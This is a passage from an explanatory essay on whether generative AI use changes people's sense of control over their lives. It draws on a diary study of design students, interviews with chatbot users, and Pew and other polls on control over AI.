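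The pattern can look different over shorter periods. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* reports a diary study that followed Chinese design students over 14 days of teaching. Students felt more capable the day after they used AI more than usual (0.043), and used AI more the day after they felt more capable than usual (0.059), but both effects were tiny. The diary study measured use, whereas Du and Yu measured how far students let AI do the creative work, so both results could be right. A student may feel more capable after AI helps her with a drawing and still turn to it more during a month when she doubts herself.

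None of this research settles whether people with an external locus of control become heavier users of AI. Testing that would require measuring people's locus of control before they took up AI and then tracking their use, which no published study appears to have done. The nearest evidence is about emotional dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a study by Wang in which a person's sense of control was among the predictors of such dependence, but this may mean only that the two are correlated. Du and Yu's result makes it plausible that beliefs about oneself come first, but it concerns confidence in writing a story, which is much narrower than a general belief about fate.

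### Who felt they had gained control

The interviews by Beacock and colleagues help explain why the surveys conflict, because people described how their circumstances and confidence affected what they got from AI. Participants recorded video diaries about their AI use, then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work between April and July 2025. The gains they reported ranged from finishing small tasks to dealing with institutions. Koh, a father in Singapore, used AI to learn about support for his autistic son and to judge how good the clinicians were. "I no longer feel that I'm out of control," he said.

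Angela, an American with several jobs who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, was one of the people in unpredictable circumstances who reported the largest gains. She treated the chatbot as a trainer, adviser and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a good circle of friends, used AI mainly for administration and lesson planning, and treated it strictly as a tool. In the diary study of design students, the link between using AI and feeling more capable the next day was similarly stronger among students who had reported more everyday hassles at the start.

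A person with few other sources of help has more to gain from a chatbot and more to lose if it fails or changes. Angela had previously relied on her best friend in much the same way. These accounts can't show whether the chatbot caused the events Angela credited to it, or whether she would have left her partner anyway.

Beacock and colleagues found that people who lacked confidence in their own judgment saw the chatbot's performance as a reflection on themselves and had larger swings in self-worth. Lila, an American, kept asking the chatbot for new versions of her work emails, got stuck, and then berated herself for wasting time. She said she had believed that "whatever ChatGPT produces is so much better than what I can do", and she had doubted herself in this way long before she used AI.

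Lila's swings in confidence make sense if she has come to judge herself by the chatbot. A good answer can make her feel more capable because she now has access to it, or less capable because she couldn't have written it. When the chatbot fails, she would assume she asked badly. Someone who trusts her own judgment doesn't blame herself for a poor answer. Teddy, a salesman, switched to a different chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. A single survey would reach Lila on either a good day or a bad one, so the same dependence could look like confidence or a lack of it.

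Isaac, a young man in Singapore's semiconductor industry, often used AI, but only to look things up, and it made no difference to how much control he felt. "I feel that in life, we always have certain control over some stuff," he said, and he traced this belief to his upbringing. He seems to have an internal locus of control that doesn't depend on AI. He is only one person, but his case suggests that researchers should measure people's beliefs about control before measuring AI's effects.

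Errors did little to put people off using AI. Rhonda, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She made the slides herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt that, overall, it had brought her much closer to her potential. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to how capable AI makes them feel than to how reliable it is. This is worrying for forecasts, because someone may keep consulting a chatbot that is often wrong about her future as long as asking makes her feel in control.

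The interviews left out people who had given up on chatbots. They also took place before AI agents that act on a person's behalf became widespread, so they mostly describe chatbots that gave advice and left the person to carry it out.

### Control over AI and control over one's life

National polls include people who avoid AI as well as those who like it, but their questions about control concern the use of AI rather than people's own futures. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* (2025) reports that 57% of Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that 61% want more control over how it is used.

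These answers may be accurate, since people usually can't choose whether a bank, an employer or a search engine uses AI. But they are weak evidence of whether people think their own efforts will decide how their lives turn out. The bookkeeper might have no say over whether training colleges use AI to sort applications, yet believe that a well-prepared candidate will get in. Someone else might have switched off every AI feature on his phone and still believe that success is mostly luck.

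Some people interviewed by Beacock and colleagues said that AI had made them more able to run their own lives, but did not say it had given them any influence over the labour market, the government or AI itself. Elsa, a German actor and writer, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. A survey of her self-efficacy would not have recorded this feeling, and a poll that asked only about control over AI would not have recorded any gain she felt in her own life.

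The two kinds of control can still affect each other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) compares the public to Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power. A driver who can't control the power at a critical moment also has less control over the race. Similarly, if an automated system rejects an applicant before anyone reads her letter, she loses some influence over her career and may start to believe that effort makes no difference.

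A newer Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, from February 2026, found that 31% expected AI to affect their own lives negatively and 23% positively. It did not measure how much control people felt they had, and people can expect a bad effect and still feel able to deal with it.

A better poll would combine a general question about control over one's life with detailed questions about AI use. The World Values Survey, conducted in many countries, already asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they have over how their lives turn out. If pollsters also asked whether people consult AI about their futures, and surveyed the same people each year, they could see whether a fall in that rating comes before or after heavy AI use.
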